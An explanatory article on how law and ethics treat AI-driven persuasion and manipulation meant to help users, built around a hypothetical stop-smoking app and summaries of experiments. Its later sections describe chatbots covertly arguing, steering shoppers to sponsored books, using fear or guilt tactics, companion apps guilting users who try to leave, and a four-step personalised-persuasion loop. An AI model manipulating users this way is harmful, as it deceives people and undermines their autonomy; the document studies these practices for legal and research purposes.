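# Legal limits on AI-driven manipulation and persuasion when the influence is meant to help

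## Background: kinds of influence and the question of good purposes

AI-driven influence is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to change what people believe or do. Some of it is meant to help the person being influenced, as when apps and chatbots encourage people to stop smoking, take their medicine, save money or give up a false belief. Some of these systems do more than advise. They may hide how they work, pay for results, or draw on a user's affection for a chatbot character. The law restricts threats and deception in many settings, and manipulation in some. Do those restrictions still apply when an AI system moves a person towards something good for them?

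In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider much of the influence that AI-generated content has on opinions, purchases and actions to be benign or even beneficial. In one of their examples, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 explained to someone who believed a conspiracy theory about the 11 September 2001 attacks how burning jet fuel could bring down a steel-framed tower. They also warn policymakers that rules against manipulation are hard to target precisely and will probably restrict useful educational, emotional and commercial applications.

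Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, observed that American law deals at length with coercion and deception but seldom with manipulation as such. He suggested that manipulation takes so many forms that a society committed to free markets and free expression struggles to regulate it. He also raised the awkward case of a smoker who desperately wants to quit and might benefit greatly from being manipulated. Interfering with a person's choices for that person's own good is called *paternalism*. The European Union (EU) has since banned some manipulative AI systems, and the smoker's case has become a practical question for the companies that build such systems.

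### Kinds of influence

*Persuasion* is influence that works openly, through reasons, accurate information or acknowledged appeals to emotion. Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, a doctoral thesis on online advertising, gives the example of a university teacher who wants students back in the classroom during a pandemic, explains why live sessions work better, and leaves the online option in place. Some philosophers limit the word to influence through reasons, which Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, describe as reasons that a person can think about and evaluate. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* also count appeals to emotion as persuasion, so long as the system explains its aims and supplies accurate information.

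An *inducement* is a benefit that someone offers to get another person to act. The teacher in Zardiashvili's example might promise chocolate cake after class to everyone who turns up. The offer gives the students a new option and removes none, since they can still stay at home and go without the cake.

*Coercion* means getting someone to act by a threat that leaves them no acceptable alternative. The standard example is the robber who demands "your money or your life". Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* defines a threat as a proposal to make people worse off if they refuse, and an offer as a proposal to make them better off if they agree. Philosophers disagree about which starting point to use when judging whether someone would be worse or better off.

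*Deception* is causing someone to hold a false belief through false statements or misleading presentation. Susser and colleagues imagine a person who wants the house clean and falsely tells their partner that the partner's mother is about to visit. The partner then reasons sensibly from a false premise.

*Manipulation* bypasses a person's decision-making or exploits weaknesses in it, usually without their full awareness. When Zardiashvili's teacher sells a car, the teacher starts with a price that is far too high. The buyer's sense of a fair price stays close to that first number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. After some haggling, the buyer pays more than the car is worth and feels pleased with the bargain.

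Scholars disagree about how to define manipulation. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, calls it pervasive but poorly understood. Much of the disagreement is about secrecy. Susser and colleagues treat hidden influence as the essence of manipulation, and count deception as one variety of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) notes that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative even though they are hard to miss, which is a difficulty for this view.

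A *nudge* is a change in how choices are presented that steers behaviour without banning options or changing prices much. A cafeteria manager who moves the fruit to eye level and the cake to a lower shelf is nudging customers. Susser and colleagues find this plausibly manipulative because it works outside the customer's awareness, unlike a nutrition label, which helps people to think. They add that a manipulative nudge may still be justified if it does enough good. Doctors face the same problem when they choose their words, since a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. Some evidence suggests that patients agree to an operation more readily when they hear of a 90% survival rate than a 10% death rate, although the two figures carry the same information.

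*Undue influence* is a legal doctrine that covers more than one technique. It lets a court set aside a gift, contract or will that someone obtained by misusing trust or power over another person. If a widow relies on her nephew for shopping, banking and company, and signs her house over to him at his urging, a court would look closely at their relationship, whether or not he lied.

Several of these kinds of influence differ in whether they are open or covert. Persuasion, inducement and coercion must be open, because an argument, a reward or a threat has no effect on someone who does not know about it. Deception is covert, since a lie fails once the listener recognizes it. Manipulation is usually covert too, while nudges and undue influence can be either.

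Kinds of influence also differ in what they change. An inducement adds a benefit to a person's options, and coercion threatens a loss. Arguments, lies and hidden cues leave the options as they were but change how the person sees them. Zardiashvili combines this distinction with a test of whether the person still has an acceptable alternative and can choose it. A teacher who uses arguments or cake to influence students passes the test. A teacher who threatens them with a gun fails, as does one who hides subliminal messages in the lecture slides, because students cannot weigh an influence they do not notice.

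### A stop-smoking app in five versions

A stop-smoking app can illustrate most of these forms of influence. Suppose an adult smoker downloads it, the company sincerely wants its users to quit, and this user would be better off without cigarettes. The purpose stays the same throughout while the means change.

| Version | What the app does | Kind of influence | Open or covert | Benefit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
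| 1. Open argument | Sends accurate information about health and money, answers questions, and makes its aim plain | Persuasion | Open | Neither |
| 2. Hidden cues | Inserts unpleasant images of cigarettes into its videos, too brief for the user to notice | Manipulation | Covert | Neither |
| 3. Payment | Pays a small sum for each smoke-free day | Inducement | Open | Adds a benefit |
| 4. Report to the insurer | Reports each relapse to the user's insurer, which raises the premium | Threat; coercion if the user has no acceptable alternative | Open, as the user knows of the reports | Threatens a loss |
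| 5. Chatbot character | Shows a character of whom the user has grown fond, hurt and disappointed after every cigarette | Persuasion, manipulation or misuse of trust, depending on the details | Partly covert | Possible loss of affection |

The hidden cues in version 2 are a *subliminal technique*, a stimulus or method that influences a person below the level of conscious awareness. It is doubtful how well such techniques work, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, popular accounts of their power are almost certainly exaggerated. They matter here because lawmakers have singled them out and because they are about as clear a case of covert influence as one could construct.

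Version 5 is the hardest to classify. It looks like an open appeal to emotion, because the user can see the character's disappointment and knows that it concerns smoking. But the user may not know that the company wrote the character to foster attachment, or that the app times its messages for moments of loneliness. If the character also hints that it will turn cold after the next cigarette, the app comes close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as emotional blackmail, a threat to withdraw friendship. And if the user has come to depend on the character for advice and comfort, the relationship begins to resemble those covered by the law of undue influence, except that one party is software.

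### Rules about method, harm and intention

Whether the app's good purpose helps the company in court depends on what the rule forbids, which can be a method, a harmful result or a state of mind.

Under a rule based on method, using the prohibited technique is enough for a violation. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* cites EU media law's long-standing ban on commercial communications that use subliminal techniques. The ban applies whatever the content of the hidden message, so a company that flashed invisible frames in a television advertisement for its stop-smoking app would break it just as a soft-drink maker would, and viewers' health would be no defence. A good purpose counts under such a rule only if the lawmaker has written in an exception, for example for medical treatment.

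Under a rule based on harm, a good purpose matters through its results, and the company's sincerity does not decide the matter. The European Commission's guidelines discuss a therapeutic chatbot, similar to version 2 of the app, that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is not likely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the long-term health benefit outweighs it. If the same app drove some of its users into severe depression, good intentions alone would not undo the harm. A cynical company would not violate this type of rule if its app did nothing but good.

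Purpose matters most directly in rules based on intention, but the result depends on which intention the rule names. A law against influence intended to change behaviour would apply to the makers of the stop-smoking app, because that is what their product is for. It would not apply to them if it forbade only influence intended to injure or exploit. Sunstein leans towards this narrower rule when he writes that the case for a legal response grows stronger as the manipulator's motives become more selfish.

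AI makes motives harder to judge. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from the human feedback developers use to improve it, without anyone intending it. The EU ban reflects this problem and now applies even where nobody intended to manipulate. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* traces how the ban's text grew broader after the Commission's first proposal.

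Actual laws often combine these approaches. The EU ban applies only when certain techniques cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so the app's hidden cues alone are not enough for the ban to apply.

### The laws that apply

Five bodies of law bear on the app, and they overlap. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans certain manipulative and exploitative AI systems in every sector. Consumer law protects people who deal with businesses. The main EU consumer law here is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which covers misleading and aggressive practices and does not require significant harm. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair and deceptive trade practices. Private law governs contracts, gifts, wills and claims for compensation, and includes the doctrine of undue influence and rules on when a person's consent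 is valid.

Rules on threats and rewards are more scattered. Criminal law and the law of civil wrongs deal with force and threats, while payments raise separate questions in areas such as medical research, where a poor person may find it hard to refuse money for joining a trial. Human rights law protects the individual's dignity and freedom of thought, but also the freedom of speech of those who want to influence others. For example, the First Amendment to the US Constitution covers commercial advertising but allows the government to regulate false or deceptive ads.

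An app that complies with one of these bodies of law can still violate another. The European Commission stresses that a system the AI Act does not ban may still be unlawful under consumer law, data protection law or anti-discrimination law.

The legal texts also differ in force. An EU *regulation*, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state without national legislation. A *directive* sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own legislation, so the details of consumer protection can vary between, say, France and Poland. *Non-binding guidance* is a public body's explanation of how it reads a law; courts may find it useful but do not have to follow it. A *court-made doctrine* is a rule that judges have developed case by case, as English judges did with undue influence.

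The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding. The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. The favourable view of the stop-smoking chatbot therefore shows how the Commission understands the ban, but a court could read the ban differently. Latvijas Banka, the central bank of Latvia, points out that the guidelines cover the original bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025, but not the bans added by a later amendment, which it says apply from 2 December 2026.

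## Whether a good end can justify manipulation

Most people would like smokers to quit, but most would dislike an app that flashes images too briefly for its users to see. Philosophers disagree about how to judge such an app if it got a smoker to quit, because they disagree about what manipulation is and whether it is wrong to manipulate people for their own good. Comparing the app with an honest but frightening photograph of a diseased lung, like the graphic warnings on cigarette packets, helps to separate the definitions of manipulation.

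### Four definitions

Susser and colleagues treat hidden influence as the essence of manipulation. They define it as influence that people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of. The hidden cue fits this definition, but the photograph does not, because smokers can see it and can easily guess why it is there. The company's good intentions do not change either conclusion, since well-meant influence can also be hidden.

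Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, objects that this definition is both too broad and too narrow. Much ordinary thinking relies on mental shortcuts that nobody notices, and influences that work through them often seem legitimate. The definition also misses cases such as an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies, since buyers may know what the agent is doing and still fall for it. Klenk also warns that if influence stops counting as manipulation once people notice it, the obvious remedy is to train the public to notice more, which puts the burden on the victims.

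For Sunstein, an influence is manipulative when it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's ability to reflect and deliberate. The word "sufficiently" is deliberately loose, because without it a friend who described an option in a cheerful voice would count as a manipulator. The hidden cue is clearly manipulative because it bypasses deliberation entirely. Whether the photograph is manipulative is harder to judge, and depends partly on what smokers understand after seeing it. If they understand the risks better, there is a good argument that nobody has manipulated them.

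Even a true statement can fail this test. Suppose health officials warn that skipping some precaution triples the risk of dying from heart disease, when the risk rises from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. Few people would be alarmed if the officials instead said that the risk rises by 2 in 100,000. Sunstein considers the choice of "triple" mildly manipulative, though perhaps justified if it saves enough lives. So the app's first version, which sends only accurate information, could become manipulative through how it presents its numbers.

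Scholars disagree about whether an influence that benefits someone can be manipulative. The philosopher Anne Barnhill ties manipulation to effects that are typically or probably against the target's interests. Sunstein rejects this restriction because a salesman can manipulate someone into buying a car they end up loving.

A third definition treats manipulation as trickery. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Under this definition, showing smokers an honest photograph of a real danger is not manipulation if the fear it causes is in proportion, but presenting a rare complication as though every smoker will suffer it is.

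Surprisingly, the hidden cue might not be manipulation under Noggle's definition. Disgust may be a fitting response to something that could kill the smoker, and if so, the cue moves the smoker's feelings towards the ideal, though in a way the smoker cannot see. Under the 1996 version, the ideal is set by the influencer's own view, so a company that sincerely finds cigarettes disgusting might not be manipulating anyone. A benevolent company would still be manipulating its users if it invented a statistic to scare them into better health.

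Klenk explains that Noggle revised the definition in 2020 mainly to cover manipulation by pressure. The revised version covers any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of giving in to pressure against one's own better judgment. Nagging a smoker to quit would seem to fall outside it if the smoker already thinks quitting is best, because giving in would not go against the smoker's judgment.

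Klenk wanted a definition that would also fit AI systems, which may have no intentions. Under this definition, an influence is manipulative if it aims to be effective and its method is not explained by an aim to reveal reasons to the person. The hidden cue reveals no reasons, so it is manipulation even if its makers mean well.

Whether a quit-smoking app manipulates users by showing them a photograph of a smoker's lung can depend on how the photograph was chosen. A designer might choose it because it shows what smoking does to a lung. But software could also try a hundred images on users and keep whichever one reduced smoking most, much as some web designers use automated tests to choose between pages. Even if the software kept the same photograph, using it would be manipulative because nobody cared whether it informed anyone.

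To detect such indifference, Klenk suggests comparing what a system showed with what it would have shown if its aim had been to reveal reasons. The comparison would miss the case in which the photograph is the same either way. Klenk also acknowledges a risk that the definition makes all generative AI manipulative, which would blur the line between its legitimate and illegitimate uses.

Under all four definitions, someone can manipulate another person for that person's good, although Noggle's makes it harder. Klenk leaves open whether manipulation could be legitimate if it benefits public health, or if a user willingly chooses a manipulative health assistant.

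### The argument for beneficial manipulation

A defender of the hidden cue could argue as follows:

1. The smoker is better off for having quit.
2. The smoker would approve of the influence afterwards.
3. The smoker keeps every option, since cigarettes remain on sale and nobody punishes a relapse.
4. An influence that meets these three conditions is permissible.

Quitting improves the smoker's health, but whether it improves the smoker's life depends on what a good life consists of. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of well-being into four families. If well-being is pleasure, the extra years of life count in favor of quitting and the lost comfort of smoking counts against it. If well-being is the satisfaction of desires, it matters whether this smoker wanted to quit. A third family lists things that are good for people whether or not they want them.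 The fourth is based on exercising virtues such as self-mastery, and a smoker who quits because of a hidden cue builds no self-mastery.

A company that uses the cue has decided this question for the user, and it may have interests of its own. Zardiashvili imagines a teacher who invents an attendance rule and, when students find out, explains that coming to class was in their best interests. The teacher does not mention that a half-empty room makes it hard to concentrate. A stop-smoking company might likewise cite its users' health without mentioning that an insurer pays it for every user who quits. Still, the first premise is fairly safe for people who downloaded the app because they wanted to stop, though much weaker for people who did not ask for the cue.

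People's later approval may not justify manipulating them, because the manipulation may have produced that approval. A cue that makes smokers loathe cigarettes, for example, may also make them glad to have quit. Klenk describes an extreme version, in which an AI system changes its users' views about manipulation until they accept covert influence as legitimate persuasion. Klenk thinks designers should not simply revise their own theory of manipulation to match their users' new views.

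One could insist on asking ex-smokers only after telling them about the cues. Sunstein expects people who discover they were manipulated to feel used and to wonder why nobody let them decide for themselves, but he allows that some may be grateful for a deceit meant to help them.

Approval given beforehand avoids this circularity. Sunstein imagines an alcoholic who tells his wife to use any technique, including manipulation, to help him stop drinking. He decides in advance how he wants to be treated, as Ulysses did when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. Sunstein concludes that such individual consent can justify manipulation. A vote in parliament cannot replace that consent, because the objection to being manipulated belongs to the individual, and a majority's wish to manipulate someone does not answer that person's objection.

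Users of the app's second version have not given such consent. Downloading the app shows that they want to quit, which is some evidence that they would accept the cues, but the company could easily ask them. Sunstein recommends asking people directly when a guess about their consent might be wrong.

The smoker keeps every option, which answers a complaint about coercion but not one about manipulation. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, wrote that manipulation leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions". A user can ignore, argue with or delete a text message about lung cancer, but can do none of these with a cue they have not noticed. The encyclopedia's discussion of paternalism makes the related point that someone who is unaware of what is happening may neither consent nor withhold consent.

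A general warning would only partly help. Sunstein thinks that if a cinema chain announced subliminal advertisements in its previews, the audience could still fairly object. Users of a stop-smoking app are better placed than filmgoers, because they came to be influenced and could choose another app, but they still could not refuse any particular cue.

**Do the three conditions make an influence permissible?** Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away. The friend's action seems right on balance, but an honest way of helping would have been better. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh.

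Shlomo Cohen, whose 2025 book the encyclopedia also discusses, denies that manipulation is always bad in some way. He counts as manipulation many of the small things people do to put each other at ease, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. His conclusion depends on a very broad use of the word and does little to defend the hidden cue, which is nothing like putting a nervous guest at ease. If manipulation is always bad in some way, the company needs to explain why it did not use the first version of the app. Its best answer would be evidence that honest messages had failed with the same smokers.

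### Welfare and autonomy

The objections rest on two reasons for protecting people from manipulation. The first is welfare, because manipulation tends to leave people worse off. The second is autonomy, a person's ability to make their own decisions, which manipulation can damage even when the result is good. Susser and colleagues regard damage to autonomy as a deeper harm than any economic loss.

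Sunstein bases the welfare argument on the philosopher John Stuart Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek. People usually know more than outsiders do about their own circumstances, tastes and values. Outsiders rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the individual. A manipulator therefore replaces a better informed judgment with a less informed one. Someone with useful knowledge could share it and let the person decide, so the choice to manipulate is itself grounds for suspicion. Sunstein accepts that a manipulator may have a good reason, for instance when time is short, when a child or a very ill person cannot decide, or when manipulation would save more lives than facts alone.

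This argument supports a rule of thumb, and Sunstein describes a case where it fails. He imagines a manipulator who, like an idealised parent, cares only about the other person's welfare, knows everything relevant and never makes mistakes. On welfare grounds, the only objection to such a manipulator is the distress people may feel if they know what is happening, but the objection from autonomy and dignity remains.

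An AI system could come closer to this idealised parent than any government official. A stop-smoking app might have data on when its user smokes, how badly they sleep, and what they wrote after their last relapse, so it would not have to rely on assumptions about smokers in general. To that extent, AI weakens the argument from ignorance.

But knowing how to change someone's behaviour is different from knowing what is good for them. Laukkonen and colleagues point out that AI systems trained to satisfy people's preferences may not serve their well-being, since users may prefer flattery to truth and quick answers to understanding. Having a lot of personal data does not make a company benevolent either, and it could use what it knows about a smoker to sell them a subscription.

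Better knowledge of a user also makes it harder to explain why a system manipulated the user instead of persuading them. If an app's data show that a user always relapses after phone calls with a brother, the app can tell the user so. Manipulation would then be easier to defend only if the user already knew this and still could not stop. More data does not answer the autonomy objection, because that objection does not depend on the manipulator's ignorance.

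However, autonomy does not always count against manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers. The student loses some control over one decision but gains more control over life as a whole. One could say the same of manipulating a smoker into quitting when the smoker wants to quit but addiction keeps getting in the way.

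### Nudges and AI designed for human flourishing

Defenders of nudges often start from the fact that some influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level, so it might as well be fruit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway car in which passengers cannot help bumping into each other. Jones, on his way to a job interview, uses the crush to push a rival candidate out just as the doors close. He cannot excuse the push by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

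The comparison is a little unfair to the cafeteria manager, who is trying to help the customers, but it does show that inevitability alone doesn't justify an influence. The hidden cue isn't even inevitable, because no app has to flash invisible pictures, whereas a stop-smoking app does have to put some message first.

Sunstein's stronger defence is that most nudges are not manipulative. Labels and reminders give people something to think about. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a harder case because it relies partly on inertia, as people never get round to leaving. He replies that people would be just as slow to join a plan they had to opt into, so any default benefits from inertia. He does not count the default as manipulation as long as officials hide nothing and opting out is easy, and he notes that people reject defaults they strongly dislike.

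A further argument in the case of smoking is that a government using frightening pictures may only be countering earlier manipulation by tobacco advertisers, who spent years linking cigarettes with happy, attractive people. Sunstein finds this plausible, but recognises that some people will answer that two wrongs do not make a right.

AI researchers now have a similar dispute. Laukkonen and colleagues, whose employers include the University of Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want developers to build systems that actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. They compare such a system to a doctor or lawyer, who knows more than the client and offers guidance but leaves the final choice to the client. They also warn that the system could become paternalistic if it contained hidden value judgments, pushed users towards a few approved values and presented its nudges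 as benevolent.

To prevent this, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which someone else defines or enforces the goals. The distinction protects people's choice of goals better than it protects them from particular methods. A smoker who asks an app for help quitting has chosen the goal, but may not know about the hidden images. Requiring consent to the goal would therefore not be enough to rule out the app's second version. Laukkonen and colleagues still offer no support for that version, since they list subliminal influence among the harms that AI safety work already tries to prevent.

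### Consequences for drafting

A legislature that wants to protect welfare has reason to choose a rule based on harm, which permits beneficial manipulation but requires evidence about how users fared. One that wants to protect autonomy has reason to forbid the method itself, which would make the hidden cue unlawful even if every user quit and was grateful.

An autonomy-based rule could still have exceptions. The case of the alcoholic supports an exception for people who knowingly agree to a technique in advance. The idea that manipulation is wrong but sometimes outweighed supports a second exception, for cases where no honest method would prevent a grave harm. Neither exception would cover a company that hid its cues from users when it could have asked for their consent.

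The choice of definition also affects what a regulator has to prove. If manipulation means hidden influence, a company may be able to comply by disclosing what it does. A rule based on Noggle's 1996 definition would require evidence of what the company believed, while one based on Klenk's would focus on what the company told its software to optimise. Sunstein conceded in 2015 that his own definition would be hard to write into civil or criminal law, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he has since proposed a legal right against manipulation.

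Drafters who choose to protect autonomy must also decide whether to protect each decision or a person's long-term control over their life. Protecting each decision makes the hidden cue unlawful the first time it is shown, while protecting long-term control lets the company argue that it freed the smoker from an addiction.

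## What experiments show about AI influence

Researchers have begun to gather the evidence needed for a rule based on harm, mostly by having volunteers talk with AI systems and measuring the effects on them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI-generated content can be as persuasive as human-written content in experiments. AI systems have since outperformed expert human persuaders.

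### Open argument

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with champion debaters and professional fundraisers. In the political experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. Some discussed the proposal with an AI model and some with a human, while a control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did. The AI models moved it a further 4.6 points.

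Much of that lead came from the volume of text. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI models produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, they did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and across all the groups the number of claims correlated closely with how far opinion moved.

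Whether the claims were true mattered much less. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much was false. Openness alone is therefore weak protection. A smoker using the first version of the app could read every message with full attention and still accept an invented statistic, so a law that permits open persuasion must also require the information to be accurate. These conversations were also not fully open, since the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human.

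The AI models also changed what people did with their money. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some first talked with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They gave about 7 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with an AI model gave about 21 pence more.

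These effects faded. When the researchers contacted the political participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. When the fundraising participants got another chance to donate, about four and a half months after their conversation, it had no detectable effect either. This matters for uses such as helping people quit smoking, where one good conversation might help for an evening but the person has to refuse cigarettes for years.

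The participants had volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, and people who would never agree to one might react differently. University of Zurich researchers avoided this problem by testing AI arguments on unsuspecting Reddit users, which raised obvious ethical objections.

### Covert argument

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden influence in everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For some participants, the chatbot behaved normally for four weeks, then began to argue quietly against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used an unaltered chatbot for the same eight weeks and then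 had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their views.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted opinion by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

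Timing explains part of the gap, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards. But even among participants whose chatbot had raised basic income within the last 24 hours, the covert effect was only 0.099. The main obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to raise the topic. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten participants never encountered it. When the topic did come up, the chatbot mentioned it only in passing, using a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

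Users of a stop-smoking app come to talk about smoking, so the app does not have to wait for a chance to raise it. A smaller test by Velez and colleagues is closer to that situation. They paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had undisclosed instructions either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but covert influence seems to work better when the user brings up the subject.

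Participants in the main covert group were also slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, which is bad for the company.

AI could covertly influence people who never use a chatbot, through posts it helps others write. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or polish social media posts on contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the slant of many posts, for example towards gun control. In simulations of a social network, these small shifts added up to a larger change in average opinion, though the researchers did not test the effect on human readers.

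### Steering shoppers

Shoppers, like users of a stop-smoking app, arrive with a subject already in mind. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, but most participants did not know this. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

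| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one | Accuracy in spotting them |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

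Accuracy here means the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book, so replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot was instructed to persuade. Hiding the persuasion weakened it because the models then limited their use of some techniques, but they still roughly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book.

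The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books lavishly, but the techniques most closely associated with success were warning about the other books and describing them in flat, perfunctory terms. A rule against false statements would not cover most of this, since a chatbot can steer a shopper by being enthusiastic about one book and lukewarm about the rest. A health app could do the same with two treatments.

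### How often manipulation appears and whether it works

How often a system uses manipulative methods does not determine how well they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the two separately. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants made choices about public policy, investments or nutritional supplements.

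All three groups received one-sided information. The first talked with a model instructed to use manipulative methods, such as appeals to fear, guilt or false urgency. The second talked with a model that had a hidden goal and was told not to deceive, but was not instructed to manipulate. The third only read cards that favoured one option. Another AI model then searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative methods and found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other.

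Despite that difference, the two models were about equally persuasive on policy. They also performed similarly on most of the investment measures, although the manipulative model strengthened people's existing views more often. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it disparaged other people or groups. These are only correlations, and a model may have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting.

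Regulators therefore can't reliably judge harm by counting manipulative messages. The 8.8% could still matter under a rule based on method, but a rule based on harm would require proof of the manipulation's own effect, because a participant who changed position may have responded to a sound argument in the same conversation.

### Emotional appeals when users try to leave

Some real chatbots behave like the disappointed character in the fifth version of the app. *Companion chatbots* are AI systems that maintain a human-like social or emotional relationship with their users. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp examined how such chatbots respond to a goodbye. On each of six apps, they ran 200 conversations in which the language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. On five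 of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies to the goodbye used an emotional tactic to prolong the conversation, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

The researchers then tested the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 more messages. When the chatbot replied that it wanted to say one more thing, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it needed them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

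Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra time, but enjoyment did not. Of 250 people who wrote again after one of the tactics, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found no sign that guilt kept people talking, which is unsurprising since they had known the character for only 15 minutes. A smoker who has confided in a character for months might feel much guiltier.

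In a further experiment with 1,137 adults, the desperate plea made people more inclined to abandon the app, warn others about it and hold the company legally liable. The "one more thing" message, which had kept people on the app longest, provoked no more of these reactions than a neutral reply. An authority that relies on complaints might therefore miss the most effective tactic.

Ninety-eight seconds of unwanted conversation is a small harm, and it might benefit someone who is craving a cigarette. The experiments measured how long people stayed in the conversation, so they cannot show whether a hurt or needy character would help people stop smoking.

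### How personalised persuasion works

*Personalised persuasion* is influence tailored to one person by using data about that person. In a stop-smoking app, it could work in four steps:

1. **Profile.** The app records what the user writes, when cravings occur and which messages the user ignores. It may also import data from elsewhere. Velez and colleagues, for example, asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences written by their usual model.
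2. **Inference.** From these records the app estimates what moves this user. If he often mentions his daughter and relapses late at night, it may conclude that he cares most about his family and is weakest after ten o'clock. Either guess could be wrong.
3. **Choice of message.** The app selects an argument, a tone and a time, perhaps a message about his daughter at a quarter to ten.
4. **Feedback.** The app checks whether he replied or smoked, updates the profile and tries again.

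The last three steps can take place within a single conversation. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a manipulative chatbot that considered the user's latest message, chose at most one tactic and then wrote its reply. It backed off if the user resisted.

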